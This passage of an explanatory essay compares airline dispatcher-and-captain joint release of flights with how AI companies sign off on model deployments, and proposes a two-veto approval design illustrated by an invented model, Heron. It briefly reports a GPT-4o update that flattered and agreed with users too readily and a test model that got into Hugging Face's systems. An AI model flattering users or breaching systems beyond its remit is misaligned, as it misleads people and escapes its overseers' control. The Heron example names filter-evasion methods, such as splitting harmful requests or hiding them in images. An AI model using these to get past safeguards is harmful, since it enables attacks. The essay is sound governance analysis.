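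A veto might not have saved the flight. Neither dispatcher saw a reason to object, so both would presumably have signed if the rules had required it. The flight needed someone on the ground who understood what freezing rain would mean for that aircraft at that airport. The Air Canada witness thought a captain would be better off with no dispatcher than with an untrained one, because "at least the pilot would do his own calculations". The same problem appeared in the monitoring experiments, where people checked less because they had a partner.

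### Canada's graded system

Canada had been considering licensing dispatchers since 1971. The airlines' association objected that there was "no evidence" that poor dispatching had ever harmed safety, and so no reason to think licenses would help. This argument was weak because the government barely monitored dispatchers, so it was unlikely to find such evidence. An inquiry in the early 1980s had recommended an approved training manual and inspections, but little had changed by 1989.

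Moshansky's commission recommended licensing dispatchers as the United States does. It also asked the government to consider grading airlines by the complexity of their operations. Dispatchers and captains would share authority at the most complex airlines, and captains alone would release flights at the simplest. Transport Canada's *Standard 725* (2025) now has three grades.

| Type | Flights it covers | Who releases the flight | Contact in flight |
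|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passenger airlines with more than six large aircraft and complex operations | Dispatcher and captain | Direct, normally within 30 minutes on domestic flights and an hour on international ones |
| B | Passenger airlines with smaller aircraft of 20 or more seats, or with up to six large aircraft and simpler operations | Dispatcher and captain | Direct or relayed, as fast as is practical |
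| C | All-cargo flights, aircraft with fewer than 20 seats, and airlines with up to three propeller aircraft of 20 to 59 seats | Captain alone | Through a ground radio station |

"Large" means at least 20 seats and a maximum takeoff weight of 100,000 pounds or more. Operations are complex if at least two of these are true: the airline has more than six large aircraft, operates more than 18 flights a day, or mixes domestic and international flights. An airline can choose a higher grade. A 65-seat jet like the one at Dryden would normally fall under Type B, so a dispatcher as well as the captain would have to approve the flight.

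Type A allows 30 minutes for contact, much longer than the four minutes the FAA generally expects. The Canadian standard is stricter in some other ways. For example, an airline's organizational chart must show that its commercial side has no authority over operational control, whereas the FAA only recommends such a separation.

Canadian rules also give captains more to check than US rules do. At Dryden, the release gave total fuel figures without showing how the dispatcher had reached them, which the Air Canada witness compared to handing the pilot a dart board. Transport Canada now requires the flight plan for Type A and B airlines to list the expected fuel burn and the fuel needed for taxiing, reaching the destination, reaching the alternate and holding, except on some very short flights. The only fuel figure the US release must state is the minimum fuel supply. Transport Canada's *Coming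 Into Force* (2026) describes the package of amendments that revised the Canadian list of required contents and took effect on April 10, 2026.

The standard also closes the gap that Air Ontario used. If a Type C airline chooses to have a dispatcher prepare its releases, that dispatcher must meet the Type B qualifications. Otherwise, the person on the ground may give the captain weather information only "without analysis or interpretation", which makes clear that the captain has to interpret it.

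Canada didn't adopt the American dispatcher license. Airlines there train dispatchers under approved programs, and check dispatchers test their competence. Transport Canada approves the check dispatchers, who act as agents of the transport minister, although each airline recommends its own candidates for the role (Transport Canada, 2021).

Under the Canadian standard, Type A and B airlines must handle disagreements before departure by following their own resolution policy, if they have one, "or the most conservative course of action". After the brakes are released for takeoff, the captain makes the final decision. The manual text in *Operation Control* uses almost the same words about brake release, so its unnamed operator may well have borrowed from the standard.

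The Canadian rule is looser than it looks because it includes the option of writing a policy. The standard doesn't explicitly forbid a policy that lets the chief pilot decide, though such a policy would fit badly with the requirement that the dispatcher and captain exercise operational control jointly.

### Leaving the decision to the captain

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, requires airlines to supervise their flights by an approved method but lets each country decide whether to license the people on the ground. In 1986 an ICAO panel recommended abolishing its dispatcher license, and most of the replies it received supported this. ICAO kept the license, citing "cogent arguments" and the fact that it was optional. Canada had supported abolishing it three years before the crash at Dryden.

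Nigeria is closer to the American model. Under the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Operations Aviation Safety Inspector Guide* (2023), airlines must employ licensed or equivalently qualified people to exercise operational control of scheduled passenger flights. A charter flight can't start until a "flight follower" on the ground and the captain agree that it is safe. European Union rules require every airline to have a system of operational control but don't require a dispatcher's veto. Canadian rules for private operators, as published by the Department of Justice Canada (2014), let the operator choose between the two systems.

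The main argument for leaving the decision to the captain alone is that everyone knows who is in command. The captain still gets forecasts and a plan from the ground, but can't assume that somebody else has already judged the flight safe. This arrangement is also cheaper and works where communications are poor. Even Moshansky's commission thought it would be unreasonable to require shared authority for small operators in the far north.

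One argument for sharing the decision is that it relieves pressure on the captain. The Air Canada witness at the Dryden inquiry described a captain who has to cancel a flight in front of a room full of passengers and then explain it to management. A dispatcher can make that decision, or at least share the blame for it. The dispatcher may also know more about the weather over the whole route.

However, even without a dispatcher veto, the captain can still refuse to fly and the dispatcher can still warn that a flight looks dangerous. The veto makes a direct difference only when the dispatcher would refuse a flight and the captain, after hearing why, would go anyway. None of the three accidents above clearly involved such a disagreement. This isn't strong evidence against the veto, because a flight that a dispatcher stopped wouldn't appear among the accidents.

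A veto might also improve dispatchers' advice. People who have to approve a flight have more reason to form their own opinion of it than people who only supply information. Air Ontario's relief dispatcher agreed at the inquiry that dispatchers only made suggestions to captains. A junior employee in that position could easily keep a vague worry about freezing rain to themselves.

### Why nobody has measured the benefit

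No published study seems to compare the safety of airlines under the two systems, and no airline has run a trial. The commission's finding that shared authority would have been safer rests on testimony about what a better dispatcher would have done on one morning. That testimony is useful evidence about Dryden, but it can't show how many accidents the rule prevents elsewhere.

Accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of airlines with and without a second veto. Suppose, using invented figures, that airlines whose captains decide alone have one serious accident in every two million flights, and that a second veto would prevent a tenth of these accidents. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about three billion flights under each system. At ten million flights a year under each, that would take about 300 years.

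If the veto prevented half of all accidents, less than ten years of accident records would be enough to show it. So if airlines without shared authority have equally good records, that is some evidence against a very large benefit but almost none against a modest one.

Countries also differ in weather, airports, air traffic control, aircraft and pilot training. And shared authority usually comes with other requirements. Canada's Type A airlines must also have trained dispatchers, a well-equipped dispatch center and direct contact with their aircraft. If they turned out to be safer than Type C airlines, the training or the radios might be the reason.

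Counting refusals would be more practical, but they leave little trace. A flight that a dispatcher refuses because of a storm may look in the records like any other weather cancellation, and when a dispute ends with more fuel being loaded, the only evidence is the aircraft's slightly higher weight. Transport Canada requires Type A and B airlines to record the safety information that dispatchers exchange with crews and maintenance staff, but it requires them to keep these records for only seven days.

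Canada's grades might still allow a fairly good comparison. An airline can use shared authority for its passenger flights and let captains release its cargo flights alone, which would hold the airline and perhaps the pilots constant. Researchers could compare diversions, fuel at landing and planning errors, which are much more common than accidents. But cargo flights differ from passenger flights in other ways. Many operate at night, for example. A better test might be an airline that has to move from Type C to Type B because it buys its fourth 50-seat propeller aircraft. Its pilots, routes and weather would stay much the same, so researchers could compare how often flights changed or stayed on the ground before and after a dispatcher had to agree.

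## Who can block an AI model's release today

Before an AI company puts a new model to use, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough, a decision called the deployment sign-off. By then, staff have usually tested whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and have added safeguards such as filters that block certain requests. The company may deploy the model to the public, to a few chosen customers or only to its own researchers, and it may require a different sign-off for each.

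No US law requires two people to agree before an AI model is released, whereas section 121.663 requires a captain and a dispatcher to agree before a flight. AI companies follow policies they wrote themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* ("frontier" models are the most capable ones) lists twelve developers that have published one. A company can rewrite its policy at any time. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

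An AI sign-off works like the one an airline dispatcher and captain share if two people must agree and no superior can overrule a refusal. It also helps if the two don't report to the same executive, who could pressure both, and if someone records or discloses refusals. The airline rule doesn't cover reporting lines or require a record of refusals.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Of the large developers' policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to the airline rule. In the version that took effect on July 8, company experts assess its models' risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff look for weaknesses in the report, which then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow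 from it.

The policy seems to require approval from both the chief executive and the officer, but it has no equivalent of the dispatch rule's "only if they both believe". It doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive wants to release a model and the officer doesn't, who the officer reports to, or who can replace the officer. Employees normally answer to the chief executive in the end, so the arrangement is more like a charter flight, where the captain shares the decision with the director of operations, than a scheduled flight.

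A dispatcher has to authorize each flight, but Anthropic publishes a Risk Report only every three to six months, and one report can cover several models. The policy partly makes up for this by including approval of "relevant" deployment decisions in the officer's duties and by requiring Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

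Anthropic may argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger because other companies' models are already about as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to release the model, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. In that case, the release needs four approvals, while an airline flight needs two. However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they can decide whether the board and the trust review their decision.

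Otherwise, the board and the trust learn of a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They get the internal feedback along with the report, so they would see a written objection that had failed to prevent approval. But the policy requires this step only after an approval, so if the officer refused and the model wasn't released, no one would have to tell the board.

Other employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. This wouldn't obviously help an employee who thinks everyone followed the policy and still approved a dangerous model. That employee would have to object at the feedback stage. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final report, which makes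 it harder to hide a bad decision from the people most likely to recognize one.

Outside reviewers can't block a release either. Anthropic must use them if a model can largely automate AI research and the public report omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review. They get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the board may not get their comments until 37 days after it receives the report. Anthropic hopes to hold the review before the board decides. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, which could embarrass the company, but by then the model may already be in use.

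The grounds for refusing have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In the February 2026 rewrite, it argued that pausing while others continued could let the least careful developers set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in the most capable models. Anthropic (2026) adds on its policy page that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

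The change makes an officer's refusal harder to defend. The old policy worked somewhat like the legal fuel minimum, since an officer could settle the argument by pointing to a missing safeguard. Now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits, and the chief executive can reasonably disagree.

### Advice at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the people who review a model's safety only advise. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations," and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews reports on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to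 deploy.

So OpenAI's leaders could still release a model even if the whole group advised against it. They also appoint the group's members. An advisory group can be very influential, since an executive who ignored its advice would look terrible if something went wrong. Dispatchers can have influence for the same reason in countries where only the captain decides, but Air Ontario's dispatchers had little influence on the flight that crashed at Dryden.

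The framework limits what the leaders may approve. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" must have safeguards even during development. These limits are useful, but the people who want to release the model also decide whether the risks are small enough.

This structure dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's and the European Union's rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

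The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses these risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, the same leaders make the final decision. But an advisory group's advice can only be as good as the tests it relies on, so it matters who runs them.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

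A committee at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, approves model releases. It is called the Launch Review forum (Google, 2026). Applications built on the models go through their own reviews, and a council of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, complements both processes.

Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1), requires staff to write a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of capability. A safety case is an argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. According to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available. That body may be the Launch Review forum, which has a very strong veto if one member's objection can stop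 a release, but none if the chair can decide alone. Because the approval requirement applies to general availability, it seems not to cover limited previews or use inside the company.

Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update but calls its new governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment. The criticism seems fair, because outsiders can't tell whether a committee is a good check without knowing who is on it and how it votes.

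Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, staff document a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend deploying it. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", make the final decision. The framework therefore lets executives delegate the decision itself, whereas the dispatch rule lets a dispatcher delegate only the signature.

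Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, has a similar structure. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with other specialists if necessary. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

The table applies the four tests to these arrangements. "Unclear" means the published documents don't settle the point, though the companies may have internal rules that do.

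| Arrangement | Who approves | Must two people agree? | Can a superior overrule a refusal? | Do the approvers report to the same executive? | Does anyone record or disclose a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled US flight | Dispatcher and captain | Yes | No | The rule doesn't specify | The rule doesn't require it |
| Anthropic, usual case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently | Unclear | One approver is the chief executive | The board sees objections that failed; refusals that succeeded are unclear |
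| Anthropic, when it relies on comparisons with competitors | The same two, the board and the trust | Yes, all four | Not the board's or the trust's, under the policy | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No | Yes, leadership can reject the group's advice | The group advises the leaders who appoint it | OpenAI publishes test findings; rejected advice is unclear |
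| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft (2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | Unclear | Yes, the officers can reject a staff recommendation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### A joint board and a test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful new models before either company deployed them. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. The board did better on the third test because its members came from both companies, so no single chief executive was in charge of them all.

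In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose's New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024) reported this, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

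So the story is true, but it concerns a limited test, not the worldwide launch of GPT-4. Nobody had asked the board for approval, so it doesn't seem to have been overruled. Microsoft already had the model, and its engineers could turn it on for some users without any action by the board. An airline captain is much harder to overlook, because the captain has to be in the cockpit. The board's later approval isn't very reassuring, because a board that objects to a test already under way has to stop it rather than simply withhold a signature.

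Poor records made the joint board's work harder to check. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's directors heard in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. A director who asked for the paperwork found an approval for only one. A signed record like an airline's dispatch release would have quickly shown which additions the joint board had approved. Neither company seems to have published the joint board's voting rules or said whether it still reviews releases.

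### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a much stronger legal footing. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change. Under those commitments, the committee is part of the foundation's board and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

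Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is not a member of the committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the foundation's board but not the corporation's. The committee therefore has a real veto on paper, because a manager responsible for OpenAI's revenue can't easily overrule it.

The committee can stop a release, but the commitments don't require it to sign off on each one, so a model can go out while the committee is busy or unaware of a problem. An aircraft, by contrast, stays at the gate if its captain is ill, asleep or undecided. The committee also gets much of its information in briefings from the company's leaders, whose decisions it is supposed to check.

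The public doesn't know whether OpenAI's committee has used this power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the AP whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes, saying its proceedings are confidential. If it has never refused a release, outsiders would need records of what it reviewed to tell whether it is timid or so respected that nobody brings it a doubtful model.

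### Objections that failed, and delays that companies chose

The best-documented objection to a launch appears in OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Some of the company's expert testers thought the new version's behavior felt slightly off, but it had done well in formal evaluations and users in a small trial had liked it. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily.

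OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that its measurements missed, but they couldn't veto the launch. Catching such problems is the main purpose of a second opinion. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" and committed to blocking future launches over such concerns, even without numbers to support them. A captain who feels uneasy about a flight can refuse it on that basis alone. Giving every tester that power would certainly delay some good models, but letting one doubtful tester demand a few more days of testing might have been enough here.

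In July 2024, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the date of GPT-4o's original launch, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The employees were complaining about pressure and lack of time, much as dispatchers with 40 flights to plan do, and it isn't clear that anyone formally asked for a delay.

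Companies have also delayed their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Shortly before, a model OpenAI was testing had gotten into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as signs of growing risk. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and expanded its monitoring. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

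Anthropic went further in November, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve.

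These expensive delays are good evidence that the companies sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but much weaker evidence that anyone could veto a release. Both companies presented the delays as their own decisions, so we can't tell whether anyone had refused to go ahead or what would have happened if the chief executive had disagreed. An airline president who cancels flights before a hurricane is acting responsibly, but passengers would still want the captain to be able to cancel a flight when the president wants it to go.

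### What the government can block

The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market, although Congress has not passed a law requiring approval of AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order is in force, but it does not require a license, and companies can legally decline to take part.

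On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

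That description is reasonable, because an official's request is hard to refuse when the same government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its models. Export controls are existing law, so the government can use them to block a model even though the testing framework is voluntary. But they are a poor substitute for a sign-off, because Anthropic's models were already in use when the government acted. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for companies to know what would satisfy the government.

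The White House has also asked companies to check themselves. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft was not among the six companies. The accord calls for controls on each model's capabilities and behavior, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. This committee must make sure the company fixes any problems found, but the accord doesn't explicitly give the committee the power to stop a release.

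Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, a company without an independent committee would now have to set one up or break a public promise, and that committee could later gain a veto.

Anthropic has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants legislation to require this of other developers. This access should help evaluators find problems sooner, since they would no longer depend on what the company chose to send them. But it doesn't let them block a release, because most employees can't do that either.

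Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with formal power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like a dispatch release, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would presumably remain unreleased. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain unintended harms their models cause.

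None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Even if Congress had passed it that month, most of its measures would not have taken effect until 18 months later, in mid-2028.

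## Designing a two-veto approval for AI deployment

Comparisons between AI and aviation usually draw on parts of aviation other than dispatch. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes rules modeled on the FAA's, under which qualified third parties would test the most powerful models and the government could block or reverse a release. That is closer to certifying a new type of aircraft than to releasing a flight. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists fifty older ways of checking or stopping a decision. They include the flight recorder, the co-pilot's right to object and the poll before a rocket launch, in which any one station can hold the countdown. The list doesn't include the dispatcher's veto. The design below is therefore an inference from the airline rule, and no AI company seems to have tried all of it.

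### Choosing the signers

The first signer should be the deployment lead, the person who will run the model after launch. They know who the customers are, what the product lets the model do, and how quickly staff can notice abuse and shut it off. The second signer, the risk lead, knows the tests of dangerous capabilities, the attempts to get around the safeguards, and what went wrong with earlier models. Two members of the same safety team would be a worse pair, even if both were excellent, because they would tend to miss the same things.

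The deployment lead and the risk lead shouldn't answer to the same executive. The deployment lead can report to the chief executive, but an independent board committee should appoint the risk lead and set the risk lead's pay. The six companies that signed the September accord have promised to set up such a committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire their outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and that they aim for the board committee to meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, a company that kept these promises would only have to add the veto, because it would already have a team that could supply the risk lead, an auditor to provide evidence and a committee to protect the risk lead's job.

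A risk lead who owns a lot of stock can gain or lose a great deal from one launch. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, which shows how much money can be involved. The risk lead should get a salary with no launch bonus, and any shares should be ones they can't sell for several years.

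### What they sign

A dispatch release states the conditions of a flight but not what anyone checked. An AI release should record both the conditions of the deployment and what people checked. Rosenbacke and colleagues would record where the evidence came from, the objections people made before the decision, who made the decision, whether the company could still reverse it, and how it turned out.

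The conditions should cover the exact version of the model and its safeguards, who may use it and which tools it has. The release also needs an expiry date, because a flight's release ends when the aircraft lands, but a model could stay in use for years under one old approval. The release should also name a fallback, usually an older model that customers can switch to, just as a flight plan names an alternate airport.

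Each signer then makes a personal statement: "I have reviewed the evidence listed here, and I believe this model can be deployed safely under these conditions." The words "under these conditions" matter because hardly anyone could honestly sign a statement that a powerful model is safe for every user and every purpose.

Each signer should write down an opinion before hearing the other's. They then share their doubts, and neither may sign while knowing that the other thinks the deployment is unsafe. The delegation rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also works here, so an assistant may enter the signature, but only after the signer has made the decision.

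### No signature, no launch

If a signer refuses, falls ill or hasn't finished reading, the model stays where it is. An announced launch date changes nothing.

The software that serves the model should enforce this by blocking access for any new group of users until both signers have entered their own keys. Such a lock might have prevented the unapproved Bing test in India. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws on nuclear controls, research ethics boards and export controls to argue that a veto must be binding and apply at a specific decision point, and that violations should have automatic consequences.

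A signer who refuses should give a reason in writing, which the airline rule doesn't require. The reason could be a failed test or a feeling that the model's answers are slightly off, as some of OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o. The signer shouldn't have to prove it.

The two then look for conditions they can both accept, such as admitting fewer users, removing a tool, tightening a filter, adding monitoring or waiting. The board committee can offer advice, money for more tests or extra time, but it can't sign for either of them. If they can't agree on conditions, the company doesn't deploy the model.

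The company also must not be able to get around a refusal by finding another signer. Each signer should have one deputy, named in advance, who takes over if the signer is ill or resigns. The refusal stays attached to the release, and the deputy can't approve the same conditions without new evidence. Only the board committee may remove the risk lead, and it should wait until the dispute is over except in cases of serious misconduct. These rules will sometimes leave a mistaken refusal in place for a while, but another test will often reveal the mistake.

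### Changing the release and stopping the model

Both signers must approve an amendment that adds users or tools, weakens a safeguard or replaces the model with a new version. Because developers change their models constantly, the signers can agree on limits in advance, as captains and dispatchers do with alternative routes. Staff could then adjust a filter within those limits without further approval.

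Restricting a model should be easier than widening its use. One signer's doubt should be enough to narrow or pause the deployment, as under the Federal Aviation Administration rule on canceling flights, and either signer should be able to make the change personally. In an emergency, the engineer on call should be able to do it too, and should then tell both signers within an hour. Restoring full use requires both signatures.

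This works because customers can usually go back to the fallback model, but some can't. If a hospital has built its scheduling around a model, cutting it off in the middle of the day could hurt people. For those cases, the release should name one person, probably the deployment lead, to make the final decision on how quickly to withdraw the model, much as the captain has the final decision in the air.

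### One release from draft to amendment

Suppose a company wants to launch a model called Heron on March 9. Heron is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so the company has built a filter to block requests for help with attacks. The filter does well on single requests. But outside testers got through quite often by splitting one harmful request into several that looked innocent. (Heron and all its numbers are invented.)

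| Item | Draft release, March 1 |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron, build 14, with filter version 3 |
| Users | Anyone with an account |
| Tools | Can write code and run it against outside systems |
| Evidence | The filter missed 20 of 1,000 single requests and 12 of 40 split requests |
| Deployment lead, March 3 | Believes the launch is safe |
| Risk lead, March 4 | Refuses, because a patient attacker would get through |
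| Status | Not approved |

The deployment lead points out that the filter stops 98 percent of single requests, and that people skilled enough to split a request may not need Heron's help. The test also included only forty attempts, so the true miss rate for split requests could plausibly be from 17 to 47 percent.

The risk lead answers that attackers don't stop after one attempt. If each split request has a 30 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries ten has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Even if that chance were 2 percent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 18 percent of the time. So the company needs to shut out people who keep trying, as well as improve the filter.

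Neither of them had proposed this at the start. It leads to a launch they both accept, three days after the original date.

| Item | Limited release, March 12 |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron, build 14, with filter version 3 |
| Users | 40 organizations that defend computer networks, after staff have checked who they are |
| Tools | Can write code, but can run it only on a closed test network |
| Safeguards | The system suspends an account after three blocked requests; staff review flagged conversations daily |
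| Restrict if | Anyone uses Heron in an attack, or the daily reviews fall more than a day behind |
| Who may restrict | Either signer, or the engineer on call |
| Fallback | The previous model |
| Needed for a wider release | Outside testers show, with 95 percent confidence, that the filter misses less than 5 percent of split requests |
| Expires | June 10 |
| Deployment lead and risk lead | Both believe this launch is safe and sign |

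They set the 5 percent limit before the new test, so neither can move it after seeing the results. The limit also determines how many attempts the test needs. Forty attempts without a miss would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 7 percent, so the testers would need at least 59.

Starting with a few users follows the practice of flight testers, who gradually expand the "envelope" in which they know an aircraft is safe. Breaking Defense (2023) recommends that AI developers do the same, though it notes that neural networks are less predictable than flight controls. Unlike an aircraft in a storm, a filter also faces attackers who search for its weak points. The 40 organizations are mostly honest, so six weeks without incident show how often the filter blocks legitimate work but very little about how well it resists abuse. The company still needs testers who try to break the filter.

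In April, the testers try 300 split requests against a new version of the filter and get 6 through, or 2 percent. The true rate is probably below 3.9 percent, which meets the limit. With the new filter and the suspension rule, an attacker has about a 6 percent chance of getting anything through before losing an account, compared with 66 percent under the old filter. An attacker who opened a dozen accounts would still succeed about half the time, so the risk lead asks for identity checks.

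| Item | Before | Amendment, May 3 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Version 3 | Version 4 | It missed 6 of 300 split requests |
| Users | 40 organizations | Anyone who passes an identity check | The filter met the limit; the check makes new accounts harder to open |
| Running code | Closed test network only | No change | Nobody has tested this tool with public users |
| Known cost | Filter blocks 1 percent of legitimate security requests | 3 percent | The stricter filter makes more mistakes |
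| Expires | June 10 | August 3 | Three months of wider use |
| Deployment lead and risk lead | Signed March 12 | Both sign again | |

The public gets Heron eight weeks late and without one of its tools. No one can know whether the delay prevented an attack, just as it's usually impossible to know whether canceling a flight prevented an accident.

Ten days later, somebody publishes a way to hide requests inside images. The risk lead turns off image uploads that afternoon without asking anyone. Uploads stay off until both signers approve a fix.

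### Where the airline comparison fails

A dispatcher may plan forty flights in a shift, while an AI company may launch a major model every month or two. AI signers can therefore spend days on a decision that a dispatcher makes in minutes, and the company should guarantee them that time. But they get very little practice, so they could rehearse on old releases with planted flaws.

Airline signers have detailed minimums to work from, such as the 45 minutes of reserve fuel. AI has no equivalent that everyone accepts, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply their criteria for accepting risk consistently. Heron's signers chose 5 percent themselves, and another company might choose 1 or 10. The decision therefore depends more on the signers' personal beliefs, and two sensible people may agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable.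 Writing the limits down before the tests helps, but the limits may still be wrong.

The government licenses dispatchers and pilots, so a dispatcher who comes into conflict with one airline can take the certificate to another. A risk lead's authority comes entirely from the employer, so it is more important to write down the qualifications for the job and to appoint the risk lead for a fixed term.

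The captain also shares the physical risk of the flight, whereas nobody who signs for Heron would be in the hospital whose network it helped to attack. Putting the signers' names on the release gives them something to lose, but too much personal risk can lead people to protect themselves at others' expense. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. After an incident, reviewers should judge whether the signers dealt properly with the evidence they had, and should not blame them for a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

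A storm is just as dangerous to a flight when a rival airline has already taken off into it. AI developers, by contrast, can argue that their own launch adds little risk given the models competitors have already released. Anthropic's policy allows this argument, and sometimes it will be correct. The release should give it a separate line, with evidence, so that everyone can see how much the decision depends on it. But the argument doesn't support the statement "I believe this model can be deployed safely". A company that wants to launch mainly because of its rivals should have to say so and ask its board to approve the exception, and both signers should still have to approve the launch.

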